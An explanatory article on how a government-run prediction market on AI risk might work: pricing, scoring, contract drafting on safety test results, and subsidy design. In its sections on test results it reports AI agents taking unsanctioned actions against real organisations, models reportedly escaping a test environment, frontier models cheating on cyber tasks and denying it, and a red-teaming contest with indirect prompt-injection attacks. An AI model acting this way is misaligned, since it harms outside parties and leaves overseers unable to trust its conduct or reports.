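# Government-run prediction markets on AI risk

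## What a public market on AI risk would be

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so a contract's price can be read as a forecast. The University of Iowa has run one on American elections since 1988, and commercial exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list contracts on sport, politics and economic figures. A government-run prediction market on AI risk would list contracts on measurable facts about the safety of AI systems, such as the share of attacks that a model resists or the share of AI-made fakes that a detector catches. The government would run or fund the trading and publish the prices as forecasts. As of December 2026, no such market is known to exist, and no known proposal sets one out in full. Most of the published discussion is American, so a scheme in another country could have drawn little notice.

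Suppose a government laboratory attacks AI models with prompts meant to get dangerous help from them, and publishes the share of attacks each model resists. A public market on AI risk could trade a contract that pays $1 if a named model resists at least 95% of the attacks by a set date, and nothing otherwise. The contract might trade at 62 cents.

### From a price to a probability

A public market on AI risk would trade yes/no contracts. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022), which urges governments to experiment with these markets, describes the simplest way to issue them. The issuer sells a "yes" and a "no" contract together for $1. One will pay $1 and the other nothing, so the issuer breaks even whatever happens. Buyers can then trade the two contracts separately. If "yes" costs 62 cents, "no" should cost about 38.

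A trader who thinks the model has a 70% chance of passing values the "yes" contract at 70 cents and expects to make 8 cents on each one bought at 62, and buying it pushes its price up. Another trader, who puts the chance at 50%, expects to make 12 cents on each "no" bought at 38, and buying those pushes the price of "yes" down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. If it settles at 62 cents, that roughly summarizes what the traders believe, weighted by how much each will stake.

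A scalar contract instead pays according to a measured number. If it pays one cent for each percentage point of attacks resisted, the holder receives 73 cents when a model resists 73% of them. The price is the average expected result rather than a probability. Suppose everyone is sure that one model will resist exactly 90% of attacks, while another is equally likely to resist 80% or 100%. A scalar contract is worth 90 cents for either model, but the yes/no contract with a 95% threshold is worth nothing for the first and 50 cents for the second. An official who worries about the worst case would learn little from the scalar price alone.

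Reading a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance assumes, among other things, that traders care only about their average winnings and not about risk. The Tony Blair Institute, in a footnote, calls this assumption reasonably robust, but hedging makes it less reliable. A company that has built its products on the named model loses money if the model fails the test, so it might pay 38 cents for a "no" contract worth only 30 to insure against that loss. Enough such buyers would hold the "yes" price at 62 cents when the true chance was 70%. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) warns of this bias, and also of small investors who herd into a contract for reasons unrelated to its value. The Tony Blair Institute counts hedgers as a benefit because they are willing to lose a little on average, which gives better-informed traders a reason to take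 part. Both points seem right, since hedging distorts a price for as long as too few traders are willing to take the other side.

Thin trading is a bigger problem. If the highest offer to buy is 54 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 70, a last trade at 62 is weak evidence of the probability, and any large trade moves the price. Fees cause a smaller error. If the fee is 2 cents a contract, a trader who believes the chance is 63% has no reason to correct a price of 62 cents. Money tied up in a contract also earns no interest unless the operator pays some. At an interest rate of 4%, a trader who pays 62 cents for a contract that settles in a year needs a chance of about 64.5% to expect the same return as from a savings account.

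A contract's price applies only to the event the contract covers. The Tony Blair Institute's paper cites a contract that paid $1 if Donald Trump won the 2024 Republican nomination and traded at 41 cents in December 2021, but it wrongly treats the price as a 41% chance of winning the election. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. In the invented example, 62 cents is the market's estimate of the chance that a model will pass one laboratory's test by one date, not the chance that the model is safe.

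### Grading the forecasts

No single outcome can show that 62% was wrong, since events with that probability fail to happen 38 times in 100. Forecasters therefore grade many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Lower is better. Suppose the market puts 62% on the model passing its attack test and 20% on a certain detector catching at least nine in ten AI-made fakes. The model passes and the detector falls short:

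(0.62 − 1)² = 0.1444

(0.20 − 0)² = 0.0400

The average is 0.0922, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by answering 50% to everything. A more confident forecaster who had said 90% and 5% would have scored about 0.006. If the model had failed, though, the market would have scored 0.21 and the more confident forecaster 0.41. Squaring the gaps penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and over many questions a forecaster gets the best score by stating honest beliefs.

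Differences between good forecasters are small on this scale. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) uses a steady gap of about 0.015 between two AI models to link forecasting tests from two periods. A government would have to settle many contracts before it could distinguish a gap of that size between its market and a cheaper method from luck.

### Four jobs for a state

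"Government-run" is imprecise because a state can take part in a prediction market in four ways, each with different costs and risks.

A government can be the operator, which issues the contracts, holds the traders' money, writes the rules and settles the outcomes. The Tony Blair Institute's main example works this way. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have issued contracts on whether it would conclude, a year later, that endorsing masks had been the better policy. The Institute chose this arrangement because it guarantees a clear answer. But the same agency would also issue the contracts, decide who wins and act on the price in the meantime. A government AI laboratory that ran both the attack test and the market would be in the same position.

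A state can instead act as a sponsor, paying a private exchange, or the traders on it, to sustain a market in questions that nobody would otherwise trade. Commercial exchanges have little reason to do this unpaid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets*, they earn their money from transaction fees, and sport made up roughly 87% of Kalshi's business as of February 2026.

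A government can also play a smaller role by supplying the test data used to settle contracts, and it may do so without having decided to. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures for about 830 occupations, and Fradkin and colleagues would settle their contracts on those figures without the Bureau having to do anything new. Similarly, once a government laboratory publishes the share of attacks that each model resists, a private exchange can write a contract on that number.

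Last, officials can simply read the prices. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* quotes Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describing Polymarket as a betting site for people who bet and a news site for everyone else. Reading prices costs almost nothing, but it limits officials to the questions bettors already find interesting.

Much of what supporters hope for needs only the last two jobs, providing good public test data and having officials look at the prices. The case for a state operator has to rest on something more, possibly trust or public funding. The Tony Blair Institute lists a reputable operator, one that will enforce the rules and not default, among the conditions for attracting serious money, and many governments could meet that condition more easily than a new exchange. Public money could also support important questions that nobody trades,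 but a sponsor can provide it without running the market.

### Who has proposed what

None of the existing proposals fully describes a state-run market on AI risk. The ones about AI mostly give the state no role, and the ones that would have the state run the market are mostly about other subjects.

Among proposals about AI, the one from Fradkin and colleagues comes closest to a public market on AI risk. They argue that few people have a strong incentive to work out which jobs AI will change and when, and they want AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors to pay for markets that would create one. The contracts would cover employment and wages by occupation one, two and five years ahead, as well as AI capabilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They complain, fairly, that Polymarket's questions on AI, such as which company will have the best model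 at the end of June, are too coarse to be of much use. But their subject is the economy, not safety, and government's only roles in the plan are to publish statistics and to be one of the audiences. The project is also at an early stage. Fradkin and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, have asked for $250,000 on the funding site Manifund for a four-month study of how to design the markets. None of that would fund the markets themselves, which they expect to cost on the order of $10 million.

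Other writers on AI are vaguer about who would be in charge. An online forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, suggests subsidizing markets so that the public and policymakers can follow what goes on inside AI companies, but it doesn't say who would run the markets. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform where people, institutions and AI systems would register forecasts and earn rewards for good ones. Loss of control over AI is among the dangers that prompted the idea. Public agencies could contribute forecasts, but by design, no single institution would control the platform.

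Three proposals call for governments to use prediction markets, though none deals with AI. The Tony Blair Institute's goes furthest, urging governments at every level to try their own markets. It is inspired by futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme in which citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", and its examples are masks, school literacy scores and interest rates. *Let's Bet on the Next Big Policy Crisis* (Brooks and Rosenzweig, 2021), an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, urges American policymakers to use markets for foreign affairs and cybersecurity. Lucas and Mormann propose markets for climate policy, where traders would bet on climate outcomes under different policies.

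Governments have some experience with forecasting of this kind, nearly all of it internal. As Brooks and Rosenzweig recount, the US Defense Department planned a public market on instability in the Middle East and dropped it in 2003 after two senators denounced it. In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a market on their classified networks for staff with top-secret clearance. Asterisk describes other small internal trials, including one by British government analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo, urges the US Director of National Intelligence to revive such work by pooling the probability estimates of many analysts. The proposal involves no betting, is meant for officials rather than the public, and does not cover AI risk. According to the memo, past attempts to bring such estimates into intelligence analysis have "fallen flat due in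 large part to internal politics".

The closest thing to a government program for forecasting AI is a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025. It would have the National Science Foundation run a recurring contest for forecasts about AI and jobs, with $6 million to spend through 2030. The questions could include how AI models will score on benchmarks, and the Foundation would have to release and score questions at least every six months. Another agency would offer prizes for new benchmarks that measure how well AI can do people's work. The government would thus fund both benchmarks and forecasts of their results, which are much of what an AI risk market needs. But unlike in a market, entrants could win money without staking any, and there would be no price that moves from day to day. The benchmarks would also measure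 automation rather than safety.

In July 2026, LegiScan's page on the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) showed that the bill had been in a Senate committee since its introduction and had not been amended. Later that month, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better figures. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a section titled "Forecasting prize competition", as does the Senate bill.

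Some proposals would have the state get estimates of AI risk without using prediction markets. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. *How Markets Price Reality* (Goodell and Ugalde) treats prediction markets as a problem for public institutions to manage and proposes public funding for forecasting without betting.

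Abaluck offers the most developed alternative, and the only one of these proposals in which a government body would produce forecasts of AI catastrophe. A public agency or its contractor would run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate the chance of events such as an AI-assisted biological disaster over the next one, three, six and twelve months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Abaluck would use market prices as only one input among several, because a market needs active trading in every contract, while an AI forecaster can answer as many questions as the agency wants.

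That argument has grown stronger since Abaluck made it. In June 2026, Abaluck judged the best AI models to be about as good at forecasting as the median member of the public, and still behind proven human experts. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on standard questions, at a fraction of the cost and delay of hiring a team of people. It is not yet clear how well that skill carries over to less standard questions, such as what would follow if some condition were met, and many questions about AI risk take that form.

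## Writing contracts on test results

Someone has to decide afterward which forecasts were right, whether they came from traders or AI systems. Nobody could settle a bet on whether AI models are too easy to trick. It is much easier to settle a bet on whether a specific version of a model will resist at least 95% of a fixed set of 2,000 attacks on June 1, though even that wording leaves gaps that two honest traders could disagree about.

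### What a contract has to fix

Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a workable contract. Verifiability means anyone can check the outcome objectively. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 fails this test, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. Stability means someone keeps publishing the figure, measured the same way, for as long as the contract runs, which rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. Robustness to gaming means no trader can move the outcome. A few million dollars could distort the headcount of a small firm but not national employment in a large occupation. Attention means enough people care about the question to trade on it.

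Abaluck wants forecasts precise enough to trigger regulation, with questions as exact as Polymarket or Kalshi contracts, and breaks each question into five parts. In the worked example, the condition is that OpenAI gives programmers general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that meets a threshold of at least a million deaths. The date is June 1, 2029, and the scope is the whole world. The causal role is that access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it.

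The example is far more precise than most public talk about AI risk, but it would still make a bad contract. It describes the enhanced safeguards only by examples (refusal training, identity checks for high-risk biology questions, tiered access), so traders could not tell whether OpenAI would meet the condition by adopting two of the three. The causal clause is worse, because it fails the standard of Fradkin and colleagues for the same reason as the Cheerios contract. A commission might need years to decide what part a chatbot had played in an epidemic, and traders would in effect be betting on what the commission would conclude.

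Laboratory tests make it easier to establish what caused a failure. The tester decides which model faces which attack, so if the model hands over a patient's records, nobody has to argue about the cause. This is a good reason to base a market on test results rather than on events in the world, although it remains unclear how well the results indicate the risk of a catastrophe.

### Three candidate outcomes

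The best-documented source for a contract on attacks is a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for instance by leaking private data or making forbidden purchases. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The attackers did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and attackers could appeal to experts at AISI.

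Afterward the researchers picked out 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them on 19 models, checking how many of the 44 kinds of bad behavior they could produce in one, ten or a hundred tries. Depending on how one counts, the share of attacks resisted could be almost anything:

| What is counted | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in the contest | about 96.6% |
| Every user session in the contest | 87.3% |
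| Kinds of behavior, after one try with a selected attack | 40% to 80%, depending on the model |
| Kinds of behavior, after ten tries | close to zero for most models |

A contract with a 95% threshold would pay out on the first count and on none of the others.

Even with the count fixed, an open contest is an unreliable basis for settlement, because the score depends on the attackers as well as the model. Gray Swan introduced new behaviors and new agent abilities each week. It offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the number and speed of successes, which gave attackers a reason to concentrate on whichever model seemed weakest. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. The score also depends on the mix of attacks. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material such as a web page the model reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while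 attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. If the next contest drew more indirect attacks, the average failure rate would rise even if the models hadn't changed.

A fixed set like the 4,700 attacks is a better basis for a contract because every model is given the same test. The set is still biased, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked on the models of early 2025. They planned to keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not train against the attacks, and to refresh the set through later contests. Those contests have gone ahead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of a Gray Swan contest on indirect attacks between late 2025 and August 2026, with the British and American testing bodies and several large AI developers as partners. This is the closest the field has to a regular series. But it depends on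 one private company and on the goodwill of developers whose models are under attack, so it would struggle to pass the stability test.

A contract on a detection rate needs to specify even more. A detector that labels every picture as AI-made catches 100% of the fakes, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine items wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. On a test with 500 of each, it flags 475 fakes and 25 genuine pictures, so 95% of its warnings are right. On a news site where 20 of every 1,000 pictures are fake, it flags 19 fakes and 49 genuine pictures, so only 28% of its warnings are right.

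The choice of fakes can change the result just as much. Suppose a detector catches 98% of pictures from an old image generator and 60% from a new one. Its detection rate is 90.4% if the test has four pictures from the old generator for every one from the new, and 79% if it has equal numbers. A contract could require the detector to catch at least 90% of fakes while flagging at most 1% of genuine pictures, with the fakes drawn equally from ten named generators. But by the settlement date, most people making fakes may have switched to a generator that isn't on the list.

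The number of reported serious incidents is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest of the three to settle. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cybersecurity test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract could count that as one incident, one per company or one per target, or exclude it because it began inside a test. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where no outsider could be harmed. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share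 models. The contract would have to specify whether press reports are enough to count an incident.

A count of reports also measures the willingness to report. If a new law required companies to disclose incidents, the count could double in a year when AI systems did less harm, and a company that didn't report its incidents would lower it. Incidents make the news, so a contract on them would easily pass the test of attention, but it does badly on the other three. A contract on a fixed set of attacks has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It would be fairly easy to settle, but without a subsidy it would probably attract few traders.

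### Why one model gets several scores

A score depends on the model, the software around it and the tester's effort. AISI found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power in a test changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. The American government's testing body, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the same problem when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) notes that its scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and budget. The model performed about as well as American models about two months old according to DeepSeek's own figures, but only as well as one about eight months old according to CAISI's.

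Two testers can also test the same model under different settings. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers ran American models for comparison with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. Customers get the same models with the safeguards on. Whether the safeguards are on could matter more to a contract about safety than anything else in its rules.

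Leaks are a slower problem. Once test questions are public, they tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the two tests use different kinds of tasks, so it may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench.

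A benchmark can become unreliable before a contract based on it settles, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real software problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A two-year contract written at the launch would still have had six months to run. An ordinary cancellation rule would not have helped, because testers kept publishing scores, including CAISI in May 2026, and the contract would have settled on a score that OpenAI no longer trusted.

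Stability therefore conflicts with good testing. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed an independent AI testing body modeled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which revises its crash tests partly because carmakers learn to do well on the old ones. Such revisions make sense for safety, but they cause problems for anyone holding a three-year contract on the old test. The practical answer is probably contracts of about six months, each on a new set of secret questions, although the market would then lose the long-range view that makes forecasts valuable to planners.

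Models may also notice that they are in a test. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five leading models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These results make it unwise to assume that no model would behave well because it recognized a safety test, though neither shows a model doing so. A pass rate earned that way would overstate how well the model behaves with customers.

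### What the government testing bodies publish

The American body has had three names in under three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change is consistent with an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal use. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on NASA. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, lists the center's output as guidance documents, research agreements and, every few months, an assessment of a particular model. Since 2025 those assessments have mostly covered Chinese models, using American ones for comparison.

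CAISI can work quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on July 8 and published a summary on July 17 (CAISI 2026). Some of the findings would suit a market on AI risk. For example, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. But CAISI assesses models after they are released, not on a fixed schedule, and the tests change from one assessment to the next. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the two governments could run only some of their usual tests on it, so its overall score for cyber ability came from one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from many more. NIST also revised the Kimi K3 page three weeks after publishing it, so a contract settled on the first version would have been open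 to challenge.

Contracts can't settle on most of the US government's test results for American models because those results aren't public. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but disclosed neither the document nor the measures in it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

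AISI publishes more, often several items a month, and does cover American models. In the spring of 2026 it reported on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The timing of its publications also depends on events. The closest it has to a regular series is the Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. No second edition had come out by late October 2026.

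The best-designed source of test results is a NIST program, opened in the summer of 2026, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on secret data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* promise common scoring, public results and continuous testing, which is close to what a market needs. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the first evaluation period. The first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, which are the wrong subjects for a market on AI risk. NIST plans to add more tasks, and an attack test would fit the format.

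For now, neither government publishes a safety measure regularly enough to settle a contract with a fixed date. A state that wanted a market would first have to commit to running the same kind of test on announced days and publishing the result whatever it was. Traders would need to trust the promise to publish. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST included a statement by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". Traders might wonder how promptly the same department would publish a bad score for an American model. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would not reassure those traders.

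### Shut down or renamed?

The first renaming has already led to a settlement dispute. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, ran two questions on the fate of the US AI Safety Institute, and they were settled in opposite ways based on the same event.

The only rule for Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* was that it would resolve YES if the institute "closes down" during Trump's second term. In June 2025, just after the institute became CAISI, a trader asked the site's moderators to resolve the question YES. A moderator replied "OK, sure." In the comments, one side argued that a new name was poor evidence of closure. A trader who had bet on YES answered that if someone uses parts of your car to build a boat, your car has ceased to exist. The question's creator then said they had mainly been concerned with whether the institute would stop working on existential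 risk from AI, and were unsure whether to reverse the result. It stayed at YES.

The other question drew 65 traders, compared with 11 for the first. Manifold's *Will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute be announced* originally asked whether Trump would shut the institute down in 2025. The author later changed it to whether a shutdown would be announced that year, because people might disagree over whether Trump was responsible. The author also ruled that a congressional budget with no money for the institute would count as an announcement, but a request from the president alone would not. One trader asked what would happen if the institute was renamed or its work moved elsewhere, and apparently got no answer. In January 2026, with the author absent, a moderator decided that CAISI was a restructuring of the same organization and settled the question as NO. Another trader objected that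 this was subjective and that the moderator should have waited for the author or canceled the question.

Each result is defensible under its question's wording, since an institute can stop existing under its old name without anyone announcing a shutdown. But a trader who foresaw exactly what would happen could not have known how either question would settle. Abaluck's five parts would not have helped much, because they specify what has to happen and by when, but not who decides or how to settle a question whose subject has changed. In a real-money market, the losing traders would have had good grounds for appeal.

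### A model contract

Anyone drafting a contract on a pass rate first has to decide how many attacks the test will include. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST says in its guidance that common benchmark practice fails to quantify uncertainty. When a contract has a hard threshold, who gets paid can depend on that uncertainty. Suppose a model would resist 96% of all attacks of a certain kind. On a test of 41 independent attacks, bad luck alone would put it below a 95% threshold about 22 times in 100. With 2,000 independent attacks, that would happen about once in 100.

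Attacks are rarely independent, though. Fifty attacks on the same simulated bank will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two attacks in the same scenario is 0.1, and each scenario has *n* attacks, the test is worth only as much as this number of independent attacks:

total attacks ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1))

If 2,000 attacks are spread over 40 scenarios, they give about as much information as 339 independent attacks, and the margin of error at a score of 95% is about 2.3 percentage points. Spreading them over 200 scenarios raises the equivalent number to about 1,053 and cuts the margin to about 1.3 points. The model with a true rate of 96% would then miss the threshold about 5 times in 100 instead of 17. New scenarios cost more to build than new attacks, but they add far more precision.

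The draft below uses the wider spread. The testing body (the "Office"), the developer and the model are invented.

1. *Payout.* The contract pays $1 if Model M resists at least 95.0% of the attacks in the Office's June 2027 test and also completes at least 90% of the harmless tasks. Otherwise it pays nothing.
2. *Model.* Model M is the version that Developer D sells to programmers under that name at noon UTC on June 1, 2027, with its normal safeguards on. The Office publishes the version number that day. Later updates and new names make no difference.
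3. *Held-out test.* The test has 2,000 attacks, ten in each of 200 scenarios, and 400 harmless tasks in the same scenarios. Before trading opens, the Office gives a sealed copy to an outside auditor and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents.
4. *Frozen protocol.* The Office publishes the tools, settings, instructions and computing budget before trading opens and may not change them. Each attack gets one try in a new session, through an ordinary customer account that does not identify the Office.
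5. *Scoring.* An attack succeeds if the model carries out the forbidden act described in the scenario. Two graders who do not know the model's name judge each record, and a third decides where they disagree. The Office repeats a try that fails for technical reasons up to three times and then drops it.
6. *Margin of error.* The Office publishes the score to one decimal place with its margin of error, which it expects to be about 1.3 points. The contract settles on the score alone.
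7. *Settlement source.* The source is the Office's report on its website, due by July 31, 2027, with any corrections that the Office makes in the next 14 days. Figures from Developer D, the press or other testers do not count.
8. *Cancellation.* The operator cancels all trades and returns the money if Developer D withdraws Model M before the test, if the auditor finds that the attacks leaked, if the Office drops more than 40 attacks, or if no report appears by September 30, 2027. If the Office is renamed, merged or moved, whichever body runs the test takes its place.
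9. *Disputes.* Any holder may object within ten days after the correction period ends. Three people, named before trading opens, who work for neither the Office nor the operator and hold no contracts, rule within 21 days. They decide only whether the Office and the operator followed these rules. The operator pays nobody until they have ruled.

Without the harmless tasks in the first clause, a model that refused every request would score 100%. The customer account in the fourth clause makes the test harder for the model to recognize, but the model may still recognize it if the scenarios look artificial.

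The sixth clause will seem harsh to someone who loses on a score of 94.9%. Declaring a draw whenever the score falls within the margin of error would only move the cutoff to the edge of that margin. Traders can allow for sampling noise if they know its size beforehand, but they can't easily price a judge's discretion, which is also why the ninth clause bars the panel from considering what the question was "really" about. A scalar contract would remove the cutoff but be less informative about whether the model clears a standard that an official cares about.

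A less obvious drawback of the eighth clause is that it can make a model seem more likely to pass than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Model M takes the test and passes, a 30% chance that it takes the test and fails, and a 20% chance that Developer D expects a poor result and withdraws it. Because a withdrawal returns everyone's money, traders care only about the cases in which the test goes ahead, and the contract is worth 50 ÷ 80, or about 62 cents. An official who read that as a 62% chance of passing would be 12 points too optimistic. Treating a withdrawal as a failure would correct the price, but traders who bet on a pass would then lose money when a developer retires an old model for ordinary commercial reasons. The operator could also list a second contract, on whether the test takes place at all, and publish the two prices together.

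## Paying for the market and setting its prices

Even a carefully drafted contract can attract little trading. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the sort of market experts had long recommended. They attracted about $8,000 each on average, according to Asterisk, and some of the prices were badly wrong. A week before the Omicron variant hit, a contract on a surge in German cases traded at 3 cents. It later paid out. Markets on AI have drawn about $25 million, but on the coarse questions that Fradkin and colleagues complain about. A contract on one laboratory's attack test would be more like the COVID questions.

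### Why informed traders stay away

Suppose a security researcher has spent a month attacking Model M, the invented model in the draft contract, and thinks it has an 80% chance of passing the June test. The researcher would buy "yes" at 50 cents, but somebody has to sell. People who know nothing about Model M have no reason to, and a stranger's offer to buy 100,000 contracts should make them suspect that the contracts are worth more than 50 cents. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) argues that once people have insured themselves against an event, they should refuse to bet on it with each other, since one trader can gain only what another loses. Sports betting survives because many people enjoy it enough to lose money at it, but few people feel that way about betting on the detection rate of a fake-picture detector.

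An empty market also tends to stay empty. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock (2012) point out that a trader who posts an offer there gives away information with little chance of a trade in return, so everyone waits for someone else to go first. A sponsor can get trading started by agreeing to trade with anyone and to lose money on average. Chen and Pennock treat that loss as the price the sponsor pays for a forecast. Their example is a policymaker who wants to know the chance of a bird flu outbreak.

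### Hanson's market maker

The sponsor can leave the trading to an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices that follow a formula. Hanson's formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, uses two running totals: q1, the number of "yes" contracts sold so far, and q2, the number of "no" contracts. The sponsor chooses a third number, b, which determines how far a purchase of a given size moves the price. The program computes

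C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next "yes" contract is

e^(q1/b) ÷ (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and the "yes" and "no" prices always add up to $1. Before anyone trades, both totals are zero and both prices are 50 cents.

Let b be $100,000. C then starts at 100,000 × ln 2, or about $69,300. The researcher should buy "yes" contracts until the price reaches 80 cents, because any contract beyond that would cost more than it is worth. That takes 100,000 × ln 4, or about 138,600 contracts, and raises C to 100,000 × ln 5, or about $160,900. The researcher pays the increase in C, about $91,600, which is an average of 66 cents a contract.

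If Model M passes, the contracts pay $138,600 and the researcher makes $47,000 at the sponsor's expense. If it fails, the sponsor keeps the $91,600. If 80% is the right probability, the researcher's expected profit is

0.8 × $47,000 − 0.2 × $91,600 ≈ $19,300

A sponsor who opens a yes/no question at 50% can lose at most b ln 2, however much people trade. Suppose traders become certain that the model will pass and buy "yes" until the price is almost $1. C is then almost equal to q1, the number of dollars the sponsor will owe if the model passes. The traders have paid only the rise in C, so their payments fall short of q1 by C's starting value of $69,300, which is b ln 2.

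### What the sponsor gets for the money

If a second trader with different evidence bets the price down from 80 cents to 60 and Model M passes, the researcher still makes $47,000, but $28,800 of it comes from the second trader and only $18,200 from the sponsor. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, for any number of trades, the sponsor's bill for a given outcome depends only on the opening and final prices, so pushing the price back and forth costs the sponsor nothing extra. The sponsor is therefore paying for information, and the amount depends on how much better the final price is than the opening one.

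Large corrections earn far more than small ones. If the market price is 50%, a trader who rightly believes the probability is 55% can expect to make about $500, one who rightly believes it is 60% about $2,000, and one who rightly believes it is 80% the full $19,300. A trader might spend a month attacking Model M for $19,300, but not for $500.

Hanson advises the sponsor to open the market at its own best estimate, so that it doesn't pay for what it already knows. By late 2026 an AI forecaster could supply that estimate cheaply. If the government opened at 50% instead, the first trader to run the same forecaster would profit by correcting the price. But opening away from 50% raises the maximum loss. If the market opens at 80% and that is a fair estimate, the sponsor's expected loss is at most about $50,000. The loss can still reach $160,900 if traders correctly foresee a failure, so an agency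 with a fixed budget would have to reserve that much.

Since the bill depends on the last price, trading should close before the test begins. Otherwise someone who learns the result early could push the price to 99 cents and collect a large part of the subsidy for news that the testing body was about to publish.

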